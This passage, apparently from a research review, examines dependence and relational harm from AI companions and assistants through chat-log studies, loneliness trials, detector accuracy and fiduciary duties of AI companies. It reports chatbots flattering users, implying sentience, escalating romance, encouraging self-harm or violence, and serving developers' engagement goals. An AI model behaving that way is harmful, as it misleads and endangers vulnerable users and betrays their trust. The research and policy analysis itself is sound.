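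Ruth's assistant was at most an enabler, because it never objected when she let the dinners lapse, though it would be harsh to call that silence a harmful behavior. The scheme is meant to help assign responsibility, and Zhang and colleagues trace the AI's conduct to developers who made poor design choices or left out safeguards. But no role covers what a company does outside the conversation. The data extend past Luka's February 2023 update to Replika, but if a user posted a cold reply from that time, a coder could record it only as disregard by the AI.

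*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines more extreme conversations, from 19 people, many from a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Users or their families described the experience as psychologically harmful, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 user and chatbot messages across 4,761 conversations. A Gemini model checked each message for behaviors from a list of 28.

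Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic in some way. The sycophancy category is broad and includes restating what the user has just said, which good listeners also do. More tellingly, 37.5% of chatbot messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, for example by describing a stray thought as the basis of a billion-dollar product.

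The same people's conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Once a user had expressed such interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in the next three messages. Moore and colleagues suggest that these messages may keep people talking, but users who are already absorbed would probably both write more and invite more romance.

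The researchers checked every message about suicide or violence by hand. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages, and the chatbot responded by discouraging self-harm or pointing to outside help in 56.4% of cases and by encouraging or assisting self-harm in 9.9%. In response to 82 messages about harming other people, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in a third, although one passage of the paper gives the figure for encouragement as 17%.

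The most dangerous replies in these very long relationships were of kinds that existing taxonomies prohibit, which gives some support to sceptics about a new safety category. Under *AILuminate*, for example, a reply that encouraged suicide would be a violation. But a model that passes the benchmark's single-prompt test could still give such a reply after a thousand messages, so the logs are at least as much a reason for longer tests as for new categories.

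### What users approve of

Ifländer and colleagues argued that people rate warm, agreeable replies highly without noticing the downsides, and that training on these ratings therefore worsens relational harm. Sharma and colleagues tested both parts of this argument.

The ratings come from more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 to which Claude users had given a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was above average in conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three kinds, and in conversations where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. It was much lower where users had acted or judged against their own values, but partly by definition, since the model used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases.

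Users who had come to believe something false still rated their conversations favorably, which is some of the best evidence that the people affected by these harms don't notice them. Favorable ratings of conversations that only had the potential for harm are weaker evidence. Many of those users may have received good advice, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential also became more common in this data over the year, especially from about June 2025. A shift toward personal topics does not fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. New Claude models came out around the same time, but users may also have grown more willing to confide, or the mix of people who rate conversations may have changed. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these possible causes.

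The researchers also tested whether a preference model favors disempowering replies. Companies train these models to predict which replies people will prefer, then use them to train assistants. The researchers wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, kept the 360 most likely to produce one, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each of them 32 times. The preference model then scored the answers. If it favored disempowering ones, selecting the highest-scoring answer to each conversation would make them more common.

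Picking the highest-scoring answers neither raised nor lowered the rate by much. This suggests that training with that preference model would not make an assistant much more or less likely to disempower its users. However, the grader was unreliable and sometimes graded identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". The test also covered only one company's preference model, which was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. Training on raw thumbs-up ratings might give a worse result.

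### Why the rates differ so widely

| Study | Whose conversations | What the figure counts | Counted per | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | A random sample of Claude users | Severe potential for reality distortion | Conversation | 0.076% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Companion users who donated chats | At least one behavior related to overreliance | Transcript | 63.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Replika users who posted online | Harmful behavior by the AI | Posted excerpt | 29.3% |
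| Moore and colleagues | People who reported harm | Delusional thinking by the user | User message | 15.5% |

Much of the difference between these figures comes from who was in each sample. The figures do not contradict one another, and it would be a mistake to average them or pick the one that suits an argument. Moore and colleagues kept only logs with signs of delusion, so every participant showed some. Their results help explain how such cases unfold but cannot show how common they are.

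Thresholds differ just as much. Telling an AI about one's day counts in the donated transcripts, while severe reality distortion requires something like confirming a delusion. The closest thing to a common standard is the 8% of Claude conversations about relationships that had at least a moderate risk of some kind, but the 10.5% figure for companion transcripts measures visible harm rather than risk.

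The reported rate of a behavior depends on whether a study counts transcripts or turns. The same behaviors appeared in 63.2% of the donated transcripts and 9.8% of their turns. Longer transcripts give a behavior more chances to appear, so a study of complete chat histories will nearly always report a higher rate than a study of single messages.

A rate per conversation also can't be used to work out how many people are affected. Suppose 1,000 people each have 300 conversations a year, or 300,000 in total. At 0.076%, about 228 of those conversations would be severe. If they fell at random, about 200 people would have at least one. If each affected person had 20, only about 11 people would be affected. Real cases seem to be concentrated in a few people. One of Moore and colleagues' participants supplied 31% of all the messages, and two supplied almost half. But the Claude study did not follow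 individuals, so nobody outside Anthropic can say where the actual number falls between 11 and 200.

Harassment and violence made up 34.3% of the harmful Replika excerpts but only about 10% of all the excerpts users posted, and presumably a far smaller share of everything Replika wrote.

### How many alarms would be right

A company that wanted to help users like these would need a program to find them, but even an accurate program can produce mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of severe conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, a million conversations would include 760 severe ones. The detector would catch 722 of them and also flag 9,992 of the other 999,240, so only about 7% of its 10,714 alerts would be correct.

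In general, if p is the share of conversations that are severe, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then

share of alerts that are right = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

When p is tiny, the share of alerts that are right depends almost entirely on f. For half of its alerts to be right, this detector could raise at most one false alarm in about 1,400 harmless conversations.

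Nguyen and colleagues used three openly available language models to build detectors for their 14 behaviors, and 12 of the detectors met their standard. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of cases caught and is low if either is low. They required at least 0.70, and several detectors scored above 0.90. But they tested each detector on a set in which one turn in five showed the behavior. In 1,000 such turns, 200 would show the behavior, and the imaginary detector above would catch 190 of them and wrongly flag 8 other turns. Its F1 score would be about 0.95, and about 96% of its alerts would be right, a higher share than before only because the behavior is more common in this set.

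The drop would be larger for rarer behaviors. Parasocial trust, in which the user treats the AI's personal advice as reliable, occurred in 201 of 12,726 turns. If a detector catches 90% of cases on the test set and 90% of its alerts there are right, this implies that it wrongly flags 2.5% of other turns. At those rates, it would catch about 181 cases in the full set of transcripts and raise about 313 false alarms, so about 37% of its alerts would be right. Claims that the AI alone can meet the user's needs occurred only 16 times, so the same detection and false-alarm rates would make about 4% of alerts right.

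Real results could be somewhat better, because half of the other turns in the test sets were difficult cases that showed a different overreliance behavior. They could also be worse, because the 12 successes are the best of many configurations the researchers tried on the same transcripts. One detector had a perfect score on a behavior that occurred seven times. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their scores do not predict how many alerts would be right in ordinary use. They chose the one-to-four mix to compare behaviors fairly.

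Moore and colleagues happened to measure this effect on real messages. In a set where the model had already flagged half the messages, 61% of its positive labels were correct. In a random sample, 39% were correct (19 of 49). Human coders found 25 positives in the random sample, about half as many as the model did. Some of the study's percentages may therefore be too high, but its counts of suicidal and violent messages are not affected.

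Whether a 7% success rate is acceptable depends on what an alert sets off. If the assistant asks for the user's view before giving its own, about fourteen in fifteen of those questions will be unnecessary, but few people will mind. It is much worse to lock fourteen people out of comforting conversations to interrupt one dangerous one. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want stronger evidence for more intrusive measures, and would not let a detector alone trigger the most serious ones.

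Checking flagged conversations a second time would reduce false alarms. About 7% of flagged conversations are severe, compared with 0.076% of all conversations, so about 87% of the alerts from an equally accurate second detector would be correct if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Two language models probably make many of the same mistakes, however, which is a reason to have a person do the second check. Moore and colleagues recommend using their own tool either for broad statistics or as a filter before human review. But human review means that a company employee reads strangers' most private conversations, most of which turn out to be harmless.

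Even if no person read the conversations, monitoring them would give a company a list of its most dependent users. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the company could use such signals to increase engagement instead of safety. Monitoring meant to guard against dependence would then add to the advantage in knowledge that Dorri and Zwick describe.

### What the logs leave out

Transcripts show a good deal about how users feel about the company's power. Some of the Claude users most attached to the assistant kept memory files and elaborate instructions to restore "their" AI in a new conversation, and panicked at technical glitches. Moore and colleagues' participants invented rituals and coded messages to check that a chatbot was still the same one. They often feared that someone would erase it, which the company could do. In one log, that fear seems to have fed a delusion that OpenAI was committing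 genocide.

Chat records contain little evidence of the power itself. One woman in the donated transcripts complained that her companion had stopped sending her messages, gifts and poems. The cause may have been an update, a new limit on free accounts, or the model losing track of an earlier habit, and only the company could determine which. Chat exports can also contain hidden entries, usually system instructions, which users never see but which may influence the replies. Moore and colleagues excluded these from their analysis. A researcher with every message between a user and a chatbot may therefore still not know what the company had told the chatbot to do.

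Logs also don't show whether users had alternatives, which on Emerson's account largely determines how dependent they are. Sharma and colleagues tried to estimate this from what people mentioned. In about a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other support appeared to have collapsed, while in most it appeared to be partial. But someone with a close family may have no reason to mention it when asking an assistant for help.

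Effects on a user's later life are even harder to see in transcripts. A transcript ends when the user stops typing, whether she has recovered, moved to a rival product or got worse. Ruth's lapsed dinner would appear in her chats only if she brought it up. Even then, the chats would not show what had caused it. Finding the cause would take experiments and studies that follow people over time.

Privacy rules make this gap difficult to close. Sharma and colleagues looked at one conversation at a time because of privacy restrictions, and Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for only a limited period. These practices protect users but prevent anyone from seeing how a relationship develops. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that general collections of chat logs miss the long conversations and emotional dynamics of vulnerable users, so safety tests built on those collections miss them too. Moore and colleagues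 want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with outside researchers through secure repositories.

For now, outsiders can study only the records that reach them. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that a team at Carnegie Mellon University is studying court documents from cases of alleged harm and building simulated conversations. Court files can cover months of a person's life, including events away from the screen that no chat log covers. But they exist only because something went badly wrong and someone sued, so they cannot show how many similar relationships ended quietly or did some good.

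## What experiments and long-term studies show about dependence

As Ruth talked more to the assistant that spring, she saw less of her friends. She may have been spending evenings with it that she used to spend with them. Or she may have begun to withdraw first, because of the quarrels at home, and turned to the assistant to fill the gap. Or something else, such as a partner who disliked her friends, may have caused both changes. Her chat history could look much the same in all three cases.

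Surveys have the same problem. Imagine a town of 1,000 people, of whom 200 are lonely. A fifth of the lonely people use a companion app, compared with a twentieth of everyone else, and the app has no effect on loneliness. The app then has 40 lonely users and 40 others, so half its users are lonely, compared with about 17% of the 920 people who don't use it. Anyone who compared the two groups might conclude that the app roughly triples the risk of loneliness. Researchers can avoid this mistake by choosing at random who uses the app.

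### Adding AI and taking it away

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people exchanged over 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

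None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. The researchers randomised the kind of chatbot but let each person decide how long to talk, so the trial can't show whether heavier use caused those outcomes. Participants who had used companion apps before the trial also ended it more dependent, which suggests that some were already dependent when it began. Because everyone had a chatbot, the trial also can't show whether having one is better or worse than having none.

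Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with any AI tool they liked for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. By the end, the first group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and lower in mood than the second, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the sample at 12,365 and reports that the first group also spent less time with friends and family. Yet they had enjoyed the conversations, so asking them only about the chats would have made the chats look beneficial.

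These effects may be small. When Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) preregistered the trial in *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, they calculated that 8,000 completed surveys would be enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 52nd. A statistically significant result in a trial this large can therefore be too slight for any one person to notice.

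The instruction may also have caused some of the harm, because being told to confide in a machine every evening could remind people that they have nobody else to tell. A third group, asked to write a diary every evening, would have helped to test this. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that an AI conversation might sometimes prolong brooding and leave a person slightly less inclined to go out or phone somebody.

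In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for fourteen days and the rest for one. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03, where β is the estimated effect). They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

Few of these people were using AI for company, and 84.4% used it most often for productivity. Some wrote that, without AI, they had asked other people for help they would normally have sought from it. Asking a colleague to check a spreadsheet may also lead to social contact, such as having lunch together. If this explanation is right, an assistant can make people lonelier even if they aren't attached to it, and a test for emotional dependence would miss the effect.

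Two weeks after everyone had gone back to AI, the gap in loneliness remained and the estimate was larger (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). This is puzzling, because if AI crowds out other people, going back to it should have narrowed the gap. Participants may have kept some of the habits they had formed, or the estimates may be imprecise. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have seen it as a chance to see friends.

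Even so, adding AI made people lonelier in one trial and removing it made them less lonely in the other, and the two results together are more convincing than either alone. Ifländer and colleagues claimed that AI displaces human contact and also weakens the capacities that human relationships require. Both trials support the first claim over periods of weeks, but neither measured those capacities.

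### How a comforting chat can leave someone lonelier

Other experiments have found that AI companions relieve loneliness. The best known are in De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, which the *Journal of Consumer Research* published in 2026. Knowledge at Wharton describes one in which the researchers varied how a chatbot behaved. A deliberately useless version had no effect on loneliness, a helpful but unemotional one reduced it a little, and one that was also empathetic and friendly reduced it most. After one 15-minute conversation, the relief was about the same as from talking to another person. In another study, participants chatted for 15 minutes a day for a week and again felt less lonely.

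*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) reported a different result after two weeks of texting. The 296 participants were first-semester university students. Some texted daily with Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed around findings from relationship science. Others texted with a randomly chosen first-year student, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

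UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam, a chatbot, than after journaling. After two weeks, though, only those who had texted another student were less lonely. Sam had expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of expressed empathy can't explain the difference.

The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the comparison is complicated because the students with human partners had briefly met them in person beforehand, and because it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier sessions. Another student can also introduce someone to other people, which no chatbot in the experiment could do, though this may be one of the reasons people need friends more than a flaw in the comparison.

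These findings can be reconciled because De Freitas and colleagues' clearest result concerns how people feel just after a conversation, while the French trial concerns how their lives are going after a month. Ruth could have felt less alone after each conversation in April and still have been lonelier by May.

Longer use doesn't always harm people. The same review describes a six-week study in which college students assigned a wellness companion app ended with better emotional and general well-being than those who weren't. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness, though the drop alone doesn't show what caused it. The effect probably depends a great deal on what the conversation replaces, since someone who would otherwise have spent the evening alone isn't giving up time with friends.

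### Warmth, attachment and well-being

If some companions help and others don't, the design of the AI should make a difference. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model's responses encouraged a relationship with the user. They did this with a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal activity, which they set at five levels. Higher levels made the model joke, claim feelings and show interest in the user, while lower levels made it cool and formal.

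The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of these versions, to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares people who had relationship-seeking versions with those who had relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth session | +4 points |
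| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +6 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The warmer versions made people more attached, but the trial detected no effect on their well-being. The warmer versions also became less appealing over time, so first-session ratings overstated how much people would like them later. This is some of the best experimental support for the worry that training on quick approval selects the wrong behavior.

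Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, 0.5 on a scale that ran to 1, and the warmest version put people off. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was at 0.28. Ordinary friendliness therefore comes close to having this effect, even when a system doesn't declare its love.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from addiction. They found it in 23% of participants. They estimate that giving 23 people a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one would produce one additional case, or about four in every hundred. If the conversations were also about personal matters, there would be one additional case for every 11 people. But they identified cases by the direction of each person's ratings over the month, so the 23% includes people whose feelings changed only mildly.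 Kirk and colleagues call the pattern a signal of dependency forming, which is far from a diagnosis.

Researchers disagree about what to call such bonds. A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* concluded that the 12 studies it covered had shown neither true attachment to AI nor a distinct addiction to it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* uses the term "attachment" more readily, partly because users turn to companions for comfort as people turn to those they are close to. The trials can't settle this, because a person may be sad to lose something and want more of it without being addicted to it.

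Half of the participants talked to the AI about emotional and personal topics and half about UK politics. After a month, the emotional group had slightly worse emotional health than the political group, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who had only one conversation with the AI. Compared with them, the political group was better off and the emotional group was no worse off. So the people who talked about feelings may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed.

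That comparison looks more reassuring than the French trial, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of daily ones. The sessions were also short, and the researchers monitored participants' welfare.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Ruth's assistant also offered opinions about her partner. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people talked to AI models about conflicts, and the models either flattered them or did not. Those who talked to a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to try to repair the conflict. They also rated the model's replies as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

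In an exploratory analysis, the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view, which may explain the effect. If a later experiment confirms that this omission is the cause, the inexpensive static tests that Ibrahim and colleagues suggested could check for it, and Ruth's assistant might fail one.

These experiments come closest to testing the second of Ifländer and colleagues' claims, since making up after a quarrel is one of the capacities it concerns. But they measured only what people said they would do about a particular conflict, and someone who doesn't want to apologise in the evening may well do so the next morning. To show that anyone was getting worse at making up, a study would have to follow people through repeated quarrels and check what they did.

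The word "dependence" in the title is also stronger than the experiments support. The evidence for it is greater trust and a stated intention to return, but people also return to good services without being dependent on them. Companies should worry that people preferred the version that left them less willing to make peace.

### People who chose a companion for themselves

Trials last weeks, and most participants use a chatbot because researchers asked them to. Studies of people who chose to use one can follow longer and more intense relationships, but they make it harder to tell whether the chatbot caused dependence or whether people already prone to dependence were more likely to use it.

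For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom shared their chats. The paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users (β = −0.48, 95% interval −0.70 to −0.25). The link held when the researchers identified companionship use from people's descriptions of their chatbots or from the chats themselves. In the survey data, heavier use overall was associated with higher well-being, so time spent is a poor indicator of problems.

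The finding that attracted the most attention is that, among people who mainly wanted companionship, those more willing to confide had even lower well-being. Stanford University (2026) calls this especially striking because confiding usually benefits people in human relationships. Zhang and Zhao suspect one reason is that a chatbot has nothing of its own to confide in return.

A simpler explanation is that people who disclose a great deal are often in distress, and would have low well-being whoever they talked to. Emotional distress came up in 60.8% of the conversations with a great deal of disclosure, and suicidal thoughts in 18.0%. The finding is also less secure than the main one, because it disappeared when the researchers used people's descriptions to identify who was seeking companionship.

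The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot show which came first. People with fewer close friends were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, which fits the idea that need drives use. But the researchers found no sign that the gap in well-being between people with few friends and people with many was smaller among companionship users, as it should have been if companionship made up for a lack of friends.

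*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about the order of events, because 439 of its 1,182 Character.AI users answered a second survey a year later. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship and confide in them a year later, even after accounting for how much they had done so before. Ruth's use developed in roughly this way between March and May.

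Early use did not directly predict later well-being, and the researchers found only indirect links. People who used chatbots intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (β = 0.14). Multiplying the two gives a tiny indirect effect of about −0.02. Chatbot use, time with others and well-being were all measured in the second survey, so low well-being could just as easily have led people to stay in and use chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of the original group had also dropped out by then.

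*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* has better data for this question, from more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia who answered four surveys over twelve months. It is tempting to summarise the result as a vicious circle, in which loneliness leads to chatbots and chatbots to more loneliness. But the two halves of the circle come from different measures:

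- On a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness.
- On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

The researchers call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Other evidence also supports the claim that lonely people turn to AI. CRÉDOC (2026), a French research centre, found that relational use of AI was linked to distress and feelings of loneliness, and that 23% of people under 40 had an AI friend, lover or source of psychological support. The French trial makes it plausible that AI use also increases loneliness, and both could be true.

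Dependence and loneliness also don't always occur together. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of active users, found no significant direct relationship between session length and loneliness. It sorted users into clusters, and the two with the highest levels of problematic use were "Lonely Moderate Users" and "Fulfilled Dependent Users". A company that watched only for unhappy customers would overlook the second group, but treating all heavy use as an illness would mislabel some of its members.

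Many users say that AI companions have improved their lives. In earlier survey work by Guingrich and Graziano, companion users reported benefits to their social lives. Young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) described AI partners who had comforted them after a falling-out or given them courage. One said her companion's reminders had helped her take her medication much more regularly. Another said his companion had helped him manage stress, and he had stopped both his medication and his therapy.

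Such accounts deserve weight because people know best how their own evenings felt. But they can't observe the life they would have had without the companion. The man who gave up therapy could describe the relationship just as warmly whether he has recovered or is heading for a relapse. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) still described it as unclear whether and how companions harm or replace human relationships.

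### What each kind of study can establish

The table sorts the main findings by the question each can answer.

| Question | Best evidence | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does a chat relieve loneliness at the time? | Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues | Yes |
| Does a month of daily personal chats make people lonelier than carrying on as usual? | Trial by Fréget and colleagues | Yes, on average, perhaps only slightly |
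| Does giving up AI for two weeks help? | Trial by Zhao and colleagues | Yes, slightly |
| Does a warmer AI do more damage than a cooler one? | Trial by Kirk and colleagues | It creates more attachment, with no detectable effect on well-being in a month |
| Does flattery make people less willing to repair a conflict? | *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* | Yes, judging by what they say they will do |
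| Do lonely people turn to chatbots? | The twelve-month survey in four countries | Probably |
| Does the company's power over the assistant cause any of this? | None | Unknown |

Averages could also hide serious harm to a few people. If daily chats made 2 people in 100 lonelier by a full standard deviation and had no effect on the other 98, average loneliness would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations, too little for even the French trial to detect reliably. These trials therefore can't rule out the kind of harm found in the logs of people who became delusional.

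### A trial that would vary the power itself

Two experiments come close to filling in the last row. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a model that could draw on their earlier chats or one that could not. Participants noticed the difference easily, but it had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. The experiment varied what the assistant could recall, but not what its operators could keep or what participants could do about it. The other experiment, the imagined update to a companion app, did vary control, but only hypothetically. Having the option to go back reduced how much people expected to mourn.

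A real trial could give users of the same assistant different rights over it, each assigned by a separate coin toss.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | A month's notice, and the right to keep the old version for six months | Changes arrive without notice |
| Memory | The user can see, correct and delete what the provider stores | The provider keeps everything and shows none of it |
| Export | The user can download her history in a form that a rival assistant can load | No download |

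This produces eight groups, but researchers can test each right on everyone by comparing the half who have it with the half who don't. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, each half needs about 15.7/*d*² people. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 1,570 people in each half, or 3,140 in all. If a fifth dropped out, the researchers would need to recruit about 4,000.

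For the first six months, the assistant would behave the same way for everyone, so any difference between the groups would come from the rights themselves or from knowing about them. People with no new rights would get an equally long menu of trivial settings, such as colours, so that having a menu couldn't explain the result. In the seventh month, the provider would release an update that made the assistant brisker, as Ruth's company did in June. People with control over updates could decline it, and the researchers could see how much distress that prevented.

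The measures should include life offline, such as how often people ate with friends, and ideally the friends' own accounts. Dependence should be measured without relying on people's opinion of themselves. Researchers could ask, as the French team planned to, how much money people would want for giving up personal use of AI for a week. They could also offer everyone a free subscription to a rival service and record who switched. Emerson's rule predicts that people who can take their history with them will ask for less money and switch more often, because their alternatives are better.

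The trial would have some unavoidable flaws. Users who deleted their memories would end up with a slightly different assistant. Researchers would also be ethically obliged to tell everyone at the start that the assistant might change, and to let anyone in serious distress restore the old version at once. Both precautions would reduce the power imbalance the trial is meant to study, so it would probably underestimate the effects of an ordinary update.

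If people with more rights did better even before the update, that would be the first direct evidence that living under a provider's power harms users. If they did better only afterwards, the harm would come from how a provider uses its power, and notice of updates and a way to reverse them might prevent much of it. If the rights made no difference, relational harm would seem to come from how assistants behave and what they displace, which better design could address without changing who controls them. None of these results would refute Lange or Pettit, because their objections do not depend on injury.

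Researchers could run a trial without a company's permission by using a model with freely available weights, as Kirk and colleagues did. But they would then be the provider, and people may mind a university's power over their companion less than a company's.

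## Whether company duties and laws fit the problem better than safety tests

A trustee who invests a trust's money in a business she partly owns breaches her duty even if the investment does well, because she has a personal stake in a decision she is supposed to make for someone else. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, applies this reasoning to the companies that develop and run AI assistants. If that reasoning is sound, the company that runs Ruth's assistant has duties to her whether or not any trial shows that its power harms her, and passing another safety test would not fulfill them.

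### How a company becomes a fiduciary

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists six ways an AI system can favour one party at another's expense. One is serving the developer at the user's expense, for instance by manipulating the user to advance the developer's goals. Lange reports that Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025) call this Type 4 misalignment and observe that standard accounts of the alignment problem tend to leave it out.

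Tests of individual replies are a poor way to find out why an assistant flatters its users. It may flatter a user because human raters liked flattery during training, which can happen at any company, or because the company tuned it to keep subscribers. The replies could be identical, and only the company's records would show which explanation was right.

Lange's argument begins with three features of extended use. The company has discretion over things that matter to Ruth, including her judgment, her mental health and her time. She is vulnerable to its choices because she cannot check why it trained the assistant as it did, though she can change her settings, hold back information or leave. And she relies on the company more as she confides more.

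These features alone don't make the company a fiduciary, because an employer can have much the same power over a worker without being one. Some people, such as trustees, become fiduciaries by taking on a recognised legal role. Others become fiduciaries when they undertake, expressly or by implication, to act in another person's interest and that person reasonably relies on it. Lange argues that a company makes an implied undertaking when it designs an assistant to express attentiveness, constancy and concern, and that a disclaimer in the contract does not cancel it.

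The strength of the undertaking depends on what the system is for, how much disclosure and personalisation it invites, and how long people are meant to use it. Lange sets a threshold above which all four fiduciary duties apply, though they are stricter for a companion than for a productivity tool. The threshold is fairly low. A general-purpose assistant reaches it if someone has used it for months, set it up with custom instructions and trusted it with personal information, so Ruth's assistant would probably reach it or come close by May.

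This step is the easiest to resist. Shop assistants are attentive, but people don't take their manner as a promise to put the customer first. The inference is much more natural for an app that remembers a user's divorce and is presented as someone to lean on, but weaker for a work assistant with a friendly tone. Lange's threshold is all or nothing, so much depends on a line that is hard to draw. Where one company trains a model and another runs the app, each owes duties for what it controls. The account leaves open who, if anyone, owes duties to people who run a model on their own computers.

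### Four duties and where they conflict

| Duty | Risk to the user | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Replies aim to keep her engaged instead of serving her interests | Separate the engagement team from the people who design what affects users; have outsiders review training; record the reasons for decisions |
| Care | Harm builds up too gradually for her to notice | Monitor patterns across users; decide in advance how to respond; have outsiders review the monitoring |
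| Candour | The system implies commitments the company won't keep, or changes without disclosure | Promise only what the company will sustain; give notice and reasons; let users take their history with them |
| Good faith | The company revises the system on grounds she did not authorise | Review the grounds for major revisions; offer alternatives; involve established users |

A duty of loyalty does not forbid profit, and Lange sees no conflict in training on feedback that tracks whether users benefit. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute for such feedback, and relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows the ratings mislead but doesn't correct them because that would reduce engagement. Training on retention or revenue is a conflict of interest from the start. A fiduciary must eliminate such a conflict if possible, otherwise neutralise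 it, and if neither works, stop the activity. A financial adviser's commission is at least separate from her advice, whereas a company that trains on engagement builds the conflict into the advice itself. The measures in the table only neutralise the conflict, so Lange thinks the company must stop the activity if they fail.

A company breaches its duty of care if it could detect a pattern of slow harm but doesn't look, even if it could not have prevented the harm. This duty depends on measurement, so it cannot replace tests, but it gives companies a reason to develop the measures of dependence that current taxonomies lack. It also requires companies to watch users more closely, which Lange acknowledges is a form of power over users. A company may choose a design that keeps it from reading conversations if its aim is to protect privacy, but not if its aim is to avoid discovering harm. The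 design might be technically identical in both cases, so outsiders would again need records of why the company chose it.

Under a duty of candour, the company would have told Ruth about the June update and explained it. The duty also covers the assistant's settled habits, such as flattery. Lange argues that a warning about flattery at sign-up is not enough, because people forget it or assume that their current conversation is an exception. The assistant also has to be candid during the conversation.

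The duty of good faith covers a case much like Ruth's. A developer decides that users would be better off with an assistant that pushes back more. It expects engagement to fall, announces the change in advance and gives its reasons. This doesn't breach loyalty, care or candour, but Lange considers it a breach of good faith. He compares the developer to a trustee who invests competently and profitably but chooses investments to suit her own ideology. Users signed up for an assistant without agreeing to the company's idea of how they should live. A company may still make changes to comply with the law, prevent abuse or protect children, as long as that is its real reason.

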